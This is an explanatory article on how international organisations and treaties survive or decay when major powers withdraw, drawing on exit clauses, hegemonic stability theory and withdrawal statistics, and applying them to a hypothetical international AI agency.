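# Resilience of international institutions to withdrawal by major powers

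## What leaving an international institution means, and why it matters for an AI agency

International institutions are the organisations and treaties through which states cooperate on matters that none of them can settle alone, such as epidemics, trade, nuclear weapons or the climate. States join by choice and sometimes leave. A major power is a state whose money, market, military or technical capacity is among the largest in the field an institution governs. When one leaves, the effects can go well beyond the loss of a single member. This old problem now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). If states built one international agency for advanced AI, and the United States or China later left, what would remain of the agency?

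After a state leaves, the agency might stop operating with no successor to take over its work (institutional death). It might decay, continuing with less participation, money, compliance or activity. The remaining members might reform it, perhaps hoping to win the departed state back, or they might go on much as before. Resilience means the capacity to keep performing the agency's main function after a withdrawal, which is a stricter test than survival. For example, an AI inspectorate that kept its building and staff but could no longer enter the laboratories with the most advanced systems would have survived without being resilient.

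### Organisations, treaties and what a major power brings to them

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a United Nations University policy brief by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), defines an international organisation as a formal institution that is based on a treaty and has at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratification, in which a state confirms its signature. Some treaties create an organisation and others rely on an existing one. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, published on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate organisation. A state's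 consent to the treaty is legally distinct from its membership of the agency.

Members fund an organisation through assessed contributions, which are dues fixed by a scale, and voluntary contributions, which donors may earmark for purposes they choose. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, a member with unpaid dues can lose its vote, its eligibility for elected bodies or, in some organisations, its membership. Under UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), for instance, a member normally loses its vote in the General Conference once its arrears exceed its combined dues for the current and previous years. A donor that stops making voluntary contributions faces no legal consequence.

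The difference between assessed dues and voluntary donations matters most when a large payer leaves. The remaining members can redistribute its dues by agreeing on a new scale, but its donations are replaced only if another donor chooses to give. The United States says it has left the World Health Organization (WHO), and China is now the biggest payer of assessed dues there, but The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that Chinese voluntary donations remained low in 2025.

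When a major power leaves an institution, the lost money is the easiest loss to measure, but it is usually not the only one. A large market gives trade rules and product standards much of their force, because firms elsewhere comply in order to sell there. An institution that has to understand or inspect something also needs specialists and access to the places where it is built, and a major power can supply both. Diplomats from powerful members draft texts, push items onto the agenda and broker compromises. Their membership also adds legitimacy, since smaller states accept a constraint more readily when powerful ones have accepted it too. For an AI agency, access would probably be the hardest of these to replace, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and an agency cannot send inspectors to a data centre in a state that has withdrawn its consent.

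Institutions differ in how much they lose when a member withdraws. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) points out that the United States has regularly ended its commitment to, or participation in, multilateral institutions it had promoted. Some of those institutions decayed, while others proved resilient.

### Ways of leaving and of being absent

In the strict sense, a state withdraws when it formally ends its membership of an organisation or its consent to a treaty. In July 2025, for example, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. A state withdraws de facto if it remains a formal member but stops paying, participating or complying. The United States has moved towards this in parts of the UN system by delaying its dues or not paying them. Counts of formal exits miss de facto withdrawal because it involves no formal notice.

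Some states never join an institution. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but never ratified it, so the treaty's emission limits never bound the country that was then the largest emitter. In a boycott, a state deliberately refuses to attend, usually temporarily, as Soviet delegates did at the UN Security Council for part of 1950. A state that obstructs remains a member but uses its rights to stop the others from acting. The United States has done this at the World Trade Organization by blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body.

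The other members can also suspend or expel a state. Suspension removes some or all of its rights for a time, as when the Council of the Baltic Sea States suspended Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Expulsion ends membership, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia the same year. Suspended states sometimes then withdraw. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States after African regional organisations had suspended them over military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 488 exits since 1914, of which about 80 per cent were withdrawals and the rest were suspensions.

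Membership in one institution can also depend on membership in another. Under UNESCO's constitution, a state that the UN expels automatically ceases to be a member of UNESCO, and a state that the UN suspends loses its UNESCO rights if the UN requests it. In practice, the United States and China cannot lose their membership this way, because the UN can expel a state only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where both hold a veto. An AI agency that copied the UNESCO rule and had no expulsion procedure of its own would lose either state only by that state's own choice.

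### Exit clauses and notice periods

Whether a state may leave, and how quickly, depends on the text it agreed to. Four well-known texts each handle this differently.

| Text | Who may leave | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Constitution (1946) | No exit clause; the United States reserved a right for itself in 1948 | One year, for the United States | The United States must meet its financial obligations for the current fiscal year |
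| UNESCO Constitution (1945) | Any member | Until 31 December of the year after the notice | Debts to the organisation remain due |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Any party, from three years after the agreement entered into force for it | At least one year | Written notification; no reasons needed |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Any party that decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Three months | Notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of the events |

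Under the UNESCO rule, how long a state stays bound depends on when in the year it gives notice, ranging from almost two years for notice on 1 January to one year for notice on 31 December. The American exit announced in July 2025 takes effect at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from educational and cultural agency* (2025). In 1995 UNESCO's General Conference voted for a flat period of 24 months instead, but two thirds of the member states must accept the change, and it has never entered into force.

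The Paris Agreement also bars a new party from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years. The United States had rejoined in January 2021, so this period had ended by the time it gave notice again. The United Nations' depositary notice, *Paris Agreement* (2025), dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the shortest notice period in the table, three months, even though its subject, nuclear weapons, is the gravest. A withdrawing state must give its reasons, but it decides for itself whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The procedure does ensure that the Security Council learns of the withdrawal, and the stated reasons for it, while the state is still bound by the treaty.

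The WHO's founders deliberately left out an exit clause. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, quotes the organisation's explanation that the worldwide character of disease required a completely universal membership. For treaties without an exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Giulia Bosi, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026), reads the drafting records as permitting exit only if a member could not accept an amendment. States have nonetheless stopped taking part, and the WHO has tended to treat them as inactive members.

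The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choices. A long notice period, or an initial period in which members cannot withdraw, as in the Paris Agreement, gives the remaining members time to bargain and find other funding. It may also deter the states whose membership matters most, since a government that fears being trapped has a reason not to join. A year's notice also offers less protection if a state can spend that year preparing for work the rules forbid and begin it the day its withdrawal takes effect.

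### Threats, announcements and completed exits

Leaving an international organisation can involve several steps years apart, which press reports often treat as one. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, an explainer on a political science site, describes exit as a process that may include a threat, an announcement, a waiting period, the date the exit takes effect and possibly a return. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, and a government can change its mind until the last day. The first Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, and later the WHO. The administration dropped the first exit after negotiating lower costs, and President Biden stopped the second when he took office.

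The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not follow through on about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. They also count only 387 completed withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all states and organisations, with no increase in recent years. In about half of these cases, the state later rejoined.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it seems. It depends on what one counts as a threat, and the record of exits comes mainly from a search of news archives, which would miss a warning that a minister gave in private. Some threats also go unfulfilled because they worked, as the postal case shows, so an institution may have made concessions even though no member left. Most importantly, the figure is an average over every kind of state and organisation, and an agency with power to restrain one of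 a leading state's most valuable industries would be far from the average case.

*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) explains the gap between threats and exits by arguing that leaving is mostly a form of bargaining, and one that harms the state that leaves. The book borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", the ordinary means of seeking change from inside, and exit, to which states often turn once voice has failed. After states leave, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade them, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with them, and they win temporary seats on the Security Council less often. The last penalty doesn't apply to the United States or China, which hold permanent seats, and the others may not matter much to either government if it believes that its lead in AI is at stake.

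It can be unclear whether a withdrawal has taken effect. The UN's notice of the American withdrawal from the WHO, *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2025), states that it "would take effect" on 22 January 2026 under the terms that Congress set in 1948, whereas the notice for the Paris Agreement uses "shall". On that date, the United States declared that it had left. The WHO's Director-General replied that the members did not have to accept this until the United States had paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, which Fletcher puts at $260.6 million and Bosi's post at no less than $133 million. Before the members met in May 2026, diplomats indicated to AFP, in a report published as NDTV's *Global Health Alert*, that most members preferred to leave the American position unresolved. The meeting took note of a similar notice from Argentina and judged further action undesirable for the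 time being, according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, which records no decision on the United States. The legal question may stay open for years, but it changes little in practice because the American government says it has ended all funding and staffing of the WHO's work.

### One agency or several linked bodies

Proposals for governing advanced AI differ in how many bodies would share the work. A central AI agency would be a single international organisation with authority over the most capable systems. It would have one founding treaty, one budget and one secretariat, and its advocates often take the IAEA as their model. The agency might set safety standards, license or inspect the largest data centres and training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), and report violations to its members.

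A networked arrangement would divide the same tasks among several linked bodies, agreements and national institutes. For example, a treaty might set limits, a standards organisation might design technical tests, national AI institutes might run those tests and exchange the results, and a scientific panel might assess the risks. A state could take part in some of these but not others.

On paper, withdrawal works very differently under the two designs. One notice to a central agency would end a state's dues, its votes and its duty to admit inspectors on the same day. In a network, the state would have to leave each body separately, under that body's own withdrawal clause and waiting period, and it might quit the treaty on limits while its scientists kept their seats on the panel. But a state can announce many exits at once, as the United States did in January 2026 when it announced plans to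 leave 66 international bodies. A central agency also gives its members a reason to stay that a loose network lacks, because a state that left over inspections would also lose its vote on the standards and any technical help or shared research the agency offered.

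## Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

Whether an institution can survive a major power's withdrawal depends partly on what held it together. Hegemonic stability theory, which economists and political scientists developed in the 1970s, holds that open and stable cooperation depends on a hegemon, a single state strong enough to establish and sustain it largely by its own effort. If that is right, an institution that loses its hegemon will eventually decay. Critics reply that a handful of other states can do the same work together, and that maintaining an institution takes less effort than building one. Both sides draw nearly all their evidence from trade and money, so their conclusions may not hold in other fields.

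### The argument for a single stabiliser

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the slump of the 1930s, that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a history of the debate, lists three jobs he thought a stabilizer must do: keep a market open to other countries' exports, lend abroad for the long term when times are bad, and supply emergency finance in a crisis. Britain had done these jobs before 1914. After the First World War it no longer could, and the United States was able but unwilling. Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the Depression on the lack of a stabilizer.

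The reasoning rests on the idea of a public good, something that people can enjoy without paying for it and that one person's use does not use up, like street lighting. It runs in four steps:

1. Stable, open cooperation is a public good, because every state benefits whether or not it helps to pay.
2. A small or medium-sized state has little reason to pay, since its own contribution barely changes the outcome.
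3. A hegemon gains so much, and can supply so much of the total, that it will pay even if the others free-ride (benefit without contributing).
4. When the hegemon declines or leaves, nobody supplies enough of the good and cooperation breaks down.

Kindleberger's hegemon carries more than its share of the burden for everyone's benefit. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner proposed a harsher version in which the hegemon acts for its own advantage and may force others to share the burden. In Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), as Cohen summarises it, the strongest states build an order that suits their interests. As power shifts, rising states try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect to gain more than they lose.

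*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) explains why a hegemon would want open trade. Krasner assumed that states seek income, growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises every state's income, but it also disrupts societies because workers and capital have to move between industries. It disrupts a large, advanced economy less, since trade makes up a smaller part of that economy and its skilled workers change jobs more easily. The hegemon also gains political power, because it can threaten to break off trade, which would hurt its partners more than itself. It can persuade other states to open their trade by offering access to its market, or pressure them by competing against them in other markets. Krasner expected closed trade among a few very large states at different levels of development, because the less developed ones would gain only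 a little income while becoming less stable and more vulnerable to pressure.

This account implies that the state that loses least from a break in trade would also lose least by leaving a trade agreement. That is a problem for any institution that relies on a hegemon, because the member the others most need may be the one that withdrawal would hurt least.

### How cooperation could outlast a hegemon

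The best-known reply came from the political scientist Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that hegemons often help to create what political scientists call regimes, the rules, norms and procedures by which states cooperate on one issue, with or without an organisation. But he denied that regimes need a hegemon to last.

In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) criticized hegemonic stability theory for dealing only with the supply of regimes and ignoring why governments want them. Keohane argued that regimes reduce uncertainty about what other states will do and cut transaction costs, the time and effort that go into making and policing agreements. Common rules let a government check each new deal against one standard instead of against every other deal it has made. This saves more effort as issues become more entangled, and the remaining members still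 want that benefit after a hegemon has gone.

Keohane also argued that states can maintain a regime in conditions too unfavourable to create one. By the time a hegemon leaves, the members have negotiated the rules, hired the staff and learned how far to trust one another's reports. If they let the regime lapse and later wanted it back, they would have to do all of this again, probably with less goodwill.

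He also doubted that most regimes supply public goods in the strict sense. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, and only members of the International Energy Agency have a right to its emergency oil-sharing. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade treaty, members could deny their lower tariffs to states that refused the rules. When outsiders miss out on the benefits, states gain less by free-riding and lose more by leaving.

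The remaining argument is that a few large states can sustain cooperation because they can watch one another and respond to cheating. Keohane pointed out that the theory of public goods does not limit leadership to one state. Cohen credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the concept of a k-group, the smallest group of states that gains from cooperating even if everyone else free-rides. Each member contributes on the condition that the others do. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, concluded that hegemonic stability is only a special case of international cooperation. The theory has to assume both that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively to supply it, and Snidal thought the second assumption would probably fail.

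### A worked example

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that contributing to an institution costs a state 10 each year and gives every ordinary state, including the contributor, a benefit of 3. A state that contributes alone loses 7. Three states that contribute together receive 9 each and still lose 1. Four receive 12 each and gain 2, so the k-group, the smallest group whose members gain by contributing, has four members. Suppose there is also a hegemon that contributes as much as four ordinary states.

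| Number of partners | Each partner's net gain with the hegemon | Each partner's net gain if all keep paying after it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 3 | 11 | −1 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 |

With two partners, cooperation ends when the hegemon leaves, because each partner would put in 10 and get back only 6 (2 × 3). With five, cooperation can survive, but each partner's net gain falls from 17 to 5. Both institutions appear to work well while the hegemon is a member. A difference like this may help explain why some of the institutions that the United States has left decayed while others held up.

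The two partners contribute only because the hegemon makes them. If it paid regardless of what they did, each could stop paying and receive 12 instead of the 8 it gets by contributing. The hegemon therefore has to threaten to withhold its own share or punish them in some other way. Five partners, by contrast, each gain 5 from one another's payments even without a hegemon.

Even a group that can survive may be fragile. In a group of four, a state that stops paying gains 7 in the first year, since it saves 10 and loses only 3 in benefits. If the other three then stop as well, it forgoes a gain of 2 in every later year, so cheating leaves it worse off overall only after four more years. A government that expects to lose office sooner may not care. A group of five can survive one free-rider, but if a second state stops paying, the remaining three make a loss.

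Snidal's most surprising result was that a hegemon's decline can leave the other states better off. To illustrate with the same numbers, suppose five partners have been paying nothing and receiving 12 each from the hegemon's four shares. The hegemon then weakens and can afford only three, so the partners, no longer able to rely on it, start paying for one share each. The total rises from four shares to eight, and each partner now gains 14.

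All of this assumes that one state's contribution can replace another's. Other states can replace lost money, but they cannot give an AI agency access to data centres in the state that has left.

### Decline and exit

A hegemon's decline and its withdrawal pose different problems, though the debate often treats them as the same event. A declining hegemon loses its lead over other states but may keep paying and following the rules, while a major power that withdraws may be as strong as ever. Keohane's argument did allow for falling willingness as well as falling power. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalls expecting American "egoism" to make the country less willing to invest in leadership. But most of the debate concerned the United States while it was still a member of the main economic institutions.

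In the example, a hegemon that declines from four shares to two reduces the gain of each of its five partners from 17 to 11, perhaps over decades. If it leaves, each partner's gain drops to 5 at once. A strong state can also work against the institution from outside. If it persuades two of the five partners to leave too, the other three lose 1 each and have no reason to continue. It could also make cooperation less valuable, for example by closing its market to firms that follow the institution's rules. If each contribution gives less than 2 instead of 3, even five partners lose by contributing.

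The departed state may also keep benefiting from what the others provide. Suppose each share is worth *v* to the hegemon and its own four shares cost it 40. If it stays, it gains 9*v* − 40. If it leaves and its five partners keep providing a public good, it still gets 5*v*, so it does better by staying only if *v* is above 10. If the members can shut it out completely, it gets nothing by leaving, so it does better by staying if *v* is above about 4.4. Members-only benefits therefore give a powerful state a much stronger reason to stay. They help less if it can produce the same benefits itself, as a leading AI state might with technical expertise.

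A state that withdraws while still strong can come back with its resources intact, which is one advantage for those it leaves over a state in decline.

### Britain's decline and the interwar years

Krasner tested his theory on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, judging openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and the concentration of trade in regional blocs. By his own account, the theory explained only three. Trade opened as Britain rose between 1820 and 1879, closed modestly as its lead shrank over the next two decades, and opened again under American leadership from 1945 to 1960.

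The years from 1900 to 1913 did not fit the theory that open trade depends on a dominant state. Britain's relative position was still declining, yet trade grew faster than national income in all the major trading states except the United States. Krasner argued that free trade had strengthened Britain's exporters and London's bankers and weakened the farmers who might have demanded protection, so Britain kept its market open after its lead had begun to shrink. He concluded that states hold on to such policies until a crisis shows that they no longer work. This delay gives other states some protection while a dominant state declines, but much less if its government suddenly decides to leave.

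Krasner counted the interwar years as another failure of his theory, although they seem at first to be its best evidence, since no state led and the world economy collapsed. The United States had become the strongest economy, and the theory predicted that it would open trade. Instead, it raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930, when the Smoot-Hawley Tariff set off a wave of protection elsewhere. In 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before a conference in London that was meant to repair the monetary system. Krasner noted that the American lead was smaller than Britain's had been. The American share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than that of the next state, whereas Britain's in the late nineteenth century had been about twice as large. But he put more weight on domestic politics. A century of protection had created powerful industries that wanted more of it,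 and congressional committees gave them easy access to tariff decisions.

The interwar period resembles a dominant state's withdrawal more than its decline, although the United States was refusing a role it had never held. It suggests that a powerful state outside a cooperative arrangement can do more damage than a weak leader inside one. It also weakens the case for k-groups, since there were only a few large economies in the 1920s, yet the United States, Britain and France did not pledge to keep exchange rates stable until 1936. Keohane's distinction between creating and maintaining regimes may explain part of this failure, because the First World War had forced states off the gold standard and they had to rebuild the monetary system. Quarrels over war debts and reparations would have made cooperation difficult in any case, so the period cannot settle which theory is right.

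### Trade after 1971

In August 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold, which brought down the system of fixed exchange rates it had set up after the war. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner expected the world economy to become less open and less stable as American power declined. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) checked this prediction against later data.

The theory was largely wrong about openness. World trade grew about 1.4 times as fast as output both in the 1970s and from 1980 to 1987, almost the same ratio as in the 1960s. Tariffs between industrial countries fell so far that they hardly mattered, and international bank credit rose from $122 billion in 1972 to $1,485 billion in 1985. But other barriers spread, and the share of American manufactured imports that faced quotas and similar restrictions rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 1980 and 1983.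 Exchange rates also became less stable. Still, Webb and Krasner concluded that if the United States had ceased to be a hegemon, the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" for the theory.

The United States may have remained a dominant state, however. Webb and Krasner found that its share of the output of the OECD, a group of industrial countries, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970 and then stayed near that level until 1986. According to Cohen, Keohane later conceded that the title *After Hegemony* had been premature. The United States also kept its market open and provided emergency finance to indebted countries in the early 1980s, two of the jobs Kindleberger listed for a dominant state.

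Other large economies had begun to share leadership by then, and Keohane noted that the regular economic summits involved only seven leaders. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a few great powers can act as a "group hegemon" if an institutional arrangement lets them collaborate. The period supports Keohane's claim that cooperation can survive a hegemon's relative decline. But the United States was one of the seven, so the period provides very little evidence about whether cooperation can survive the hegemon's departure.

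The states catching up with the United States in those years, chiefly West Germany and Japan, were also its allies. Webb and Krasner thought this mattered, because states worry less about a partner's economic gains when that partner is not a military rival. Some scholars now defend a revised version of hegemonic stability theory on similar grounds. They argue that a shift of power does little harm to cooperation while the major powers want similar things, as the Western allies did, but weakens it when they disagree about how the world should be run, as the United States, China and Russia do. If they are right, the United States and China are unlikely to cooperate on AI as well as the Western allies did on trade.

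### A hegemon that works against its own institutions

Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the danger has changed. The worry in the older debate was that states would free-ride and nobody would supply enough public goods. Kahler now sees some governments, including the US government, dismantling the existing order. The United States has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, has used its allies' dependence on its military protection as leverage in tariff talks, and has started to create its own bodies, which will compete with existing ones. A hegemon that was merely in decline would have less reason and less power to do any of this.

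Kahler also gives a reason to expect domestic politics to provide less of the protection that Krasner found. In the United States, China and Russia, leaders have concentrated foreign policy in small circles of loyalists and sidelined the officials who used to sustain international cooperation. This has made their commitments less credible and sudden reversals more likely.

The evidence from trade is more encouraging. In the 1930s, other countries followed the United States into protectionism. Kahler reports that this time the rest of the world has responded to American tariffs by speeding up its own trade agreements, and that the United States accounts for less of world trade than many Americans believe. This is roughly what the k-group argument predicts when enough large partners remain. Kahler also suggests that some negotiations may benefit from American absence, because the United States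 has disrupted recent talks.

Agreements without the major powers may not achieve much. When the United States boycotted the 2025 summit of the G20, a group of large economies, most of the other members still adopted a declaration, but it was not binding and Argentina refused to support it. Kahler warns of stagnation, in which institutions survive but do little, and of fragmentation into small groups whose rules may conflict. He looks to middle powers, regional organisations and networks of officials, companies and charities to fill some of the gap, but notes that many of them depend on the major powers for security, money or permission to operate.

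By contrast, Kahler considers the major powers indispensable to nuclear arms control. He counts AI among the dangers that rival powers share an interest in avoiding and might still cooperate on, but he expects informal arrangements to be more feasible than binding ones.

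## How often institutions die or decay after a member leaves

Counting cases helps because historical examples can support either side of the argument about hegemons. Researchers have compiled records of hundreds of international organisations and the states that left them. Few of the organisations closed after a member left, but the records contain much less evidence about whether the survivors still carried out their functions.

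### Death, decay and zombie organisations

Most of this research uses data from the academic Correlates of War project, which counts an organisation as alive if it has at least three member states, a secretariat, and a plenary meeting at least once every ten years. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) treat an organisation as dead once it no longer meets all three criteria, unless another body has replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, the GATT did not die in 1995, because the World Trade Organization took over its work.

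An organisation can pass all three tests and achieve very little. By this definition, the League of Nations survived until it dissolved in April 1946, although it had failed to prevent the Second World War and its membership had fallen from a peak of 58 to 23. The political scientist Julia Gray calls organisations "zombies" if they survive but no longer deliver much to their members. Her measures of vitality cover only 67 regional economic bodies, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave open whether withdrawals turn organisations into zombies.

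Decay is a broader category than death. For the ten years before and after the United States withdrew from an institution, Heinkelmann-Wild compared how many states took part, whether they paid their share or publicly stood by the rules, and how regularly they met. An institution counted as resilient if all three measures held steady or improved, and as decayed if any got worse.

The same institution can be both a success and a case of decay, depending on the measure. In 2018 the United States stopped funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, present UNRWA as a success for its staff, who lobbied other governments for money and kept the agency working. Heinkelmann-Wild presents it as a case of decay because the withdrawal left it in a severe financial crisis.

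Even the stricter test measures only what the remaining members do, so an AI inspectorate could still pass it after losing access to the leading laboratories.

### How often organisations die, and of what

International organisations end more often than people tend to assume. Debre and Dijkstra cite a count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of the 561 organisations created since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. But many had successors. In Debre and Dijkstra's own sample of 150 organisations, 36 died, while new bodies replaced 16 and existing ones absorbed 9. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a larger dataset, in which 136 of 532 organisations died. That is about a quarter, but the risk in any one year was only 0.7 per cent.

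Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that small organisations, young organisations and those with broad mandates were more likely to die, and that shocks such as the world wars raised the risk. But Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with a specific task died more often than general-purpose ones. They also found that young organisations were more vulnerable. The risk of failure in their sample was highest in the first 20 to 30 years, so a new AI agency would start in the most vulnerable group.

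Debre and Dijkstra found only one strong protection against death, a large secretariat. Organisations with more than 50 staff faced between a tenth and a quarter of the yearly risk of death that smaller ones did, depending on the model. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council (COMECON) and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The first three died because of upheavals on the scale of German rearmament, a world war and the end of the Cold War. A withdrawal clause in the founding treaty made no measurable difference to an organisation's risk of death.

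Staff size may matter less than these figures suggest. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy, which may have made small organisations seem more likely to fail than they were. They also acknowledge that governments may give more staff to the organisations they most want to keep.

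### What a withdrawal adds to the risk

Organisations rarely die after a member withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death, and that only 7 per cent of the 136 deaths, or about ten, came after any withdrawal. The dataset's evidence on whether withdrawal causes death therefore depends on those few cases.

The count also leaves out two small organisations in which the link between withdrawal and death was clearest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas excluded them because a body with three members dies by definition when one leaves, which would make the result circular. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a military alliance that ended in 1979 after Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained.

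To separate the effect of withdrawal from other influences, they used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor changes the risk that an organisation dies in a given year if it has survived until then. The model gives each factor a coefficient, *b*. The hazard ratio, *e*ᵇ (where *e* is about 2.718), is the number by which the factor multiplies the yearly risk. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, and 0.69 means the risk doubles. The model links each withdrawal, dated by its announcement, to deaths in the following year. The hazard ratios and 95 per cent ranges below follow from the published coefficients and standard errors.

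| Factor | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member withdraws | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member withdraws | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member withdraws | −36.989 | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |
| Technical or scientific mandate, compared with an economic one | −0.755 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| First World War | 2.213 | 9.1 | 4.4 to 19.0 |

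The result for withdrawals in general is not statistically significant, and its range is compatible both with a risk of death less than half as high and with one six times as high. That range is too wide to establish that an average withdrawal does not make death more likely, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take the result as support for that view. The number and the share of members leaving had no significant effect either, but the data include very few mass departures. In half of the cases where an organisation lost members in a given year, fewer than 4 per cent of its members left.

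Technical and scientific organisations faced about half the yearly risk that economic ones did. The authors suggest that such bodies mostly coordinate or set standards, so their members have less reason to free-ride. An AI agency that wrote technical standards might share this advantage, but one that limited what its members could build would face a less technical problem.

### Founders and powerful states

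Organisations seem more likely to die after a founder leaves than after another member does. A hazard ratio of 5.3 would raise the yearly risk of death from 0.7 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, the 74 founder withdrawals in the data would lead to only two or three deaths in the following year, so the estimate probably depends on a handful of organisations. It is also not statistically significant if one dates each withdrawal from the year it took effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining states may have adapted by then.

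In some of these cases, the founder's exit looks more like a symptom of decline than a cause. The International Tin Council tried to hold up the price of tin, but in the early 1980s new technology cut demand and producers outside the council sold too much. Two founders, the United States and Brazil, did not sign the new agreement in 1982. By 1985 the council could no longer support the price, and it died in 1990, though it might have failed even if both countries had stayed.

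The coefficient for economically powerful states, −37, is much stranger. It would mean that their departure almost eliminates an organisation's risk of death, and losing a member could not plausibly help that much. Estimates like this typically arise when an event never occurs in one of the groups being compared. If no organisation died in the year after a powerful state announced its exit, the model fits the data better the closer the estimated risk comes to zero, and the software stops at some large negative number. In that case, the small standard error does not show that the estimate is precise.

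Chance could easily explain why no organisation died in the year after a powerful state withdrew from it. The data contain 100 such withdrawals, and at a yearly risk of 0.7 per cent there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence that a powerful state's exit helps an organisation survive. Like the result for founders, it is no longer statistically significant when exits are dated from the year they took effect.

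In the longer record, 51 organisations lost an economically powerful member. Of these, 44 survived and 5 eventually died, which leaves two unaccounted for. About one in ten died, compared with a quarter of all organisations. But "powerful" is defined broadly, and includes any state with one of the three largest economies in the organisation, however small the organisation is.

The five deaths also show that a powerful member can be hard to replace. Australia produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money, market power and direction, and died in 1997. A model that predicts only one year ahead would miss a decline like this, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods.

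### Resilience after American withdrawals

Heinkelmann-Wild studied whether institutions kept working after the dominant state left, a question that matters more for an AI agency. The database covers 115 American withdrawals between 1945 and 2020, including cases where the United States stayed a member but cut off all its funding, or signed an agreement and then did not ratify it.

About 65 per cent of the institutions were resilient. Organisations were resilient much more often (40 of 50, or 80 per cent) than agreements (36 of 65, or 55 per cent). These subtotals add up to 76, one more than the paper's overall count of 75. The resilient share was similar during and after the Cold War. The ten-year comparison was cut short for the most recent withdrawals, so some institutions that looked resilient in 2020 may have decayed since.

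Four characteristics made a significant difference, with the others held constant:

| Characteristic | Change in the probability of resilience |
|---|---|
| One-unit rise in an index of institutionalisation (precise rules, a large secretariat, monitoring, dispute settlement and enforcement) | +38 percentage points |
| The institution deals with human rights | +28 points |
| Each additional powerful state among the remaining members | +2.5 points |
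| The United States remains relevant to the problem | −29 points |

The last of these bears most directly on AI. Heinkelmann-Wild treats the hegemon as relevant if the others gain little by cooperating without it, perhaps because it owns a crucial asset, such as nuclear weapons, or causes much of the problem, as with carbon emissions. The hegemon is also relevant if it works against the institution from outside, as the Trump administration did when it put pressure on the remaining participants in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal after leaving it. A state with many of the leading AI companies would almost certainly be relevant to an AI agency for the first reason, and possibly for the second.

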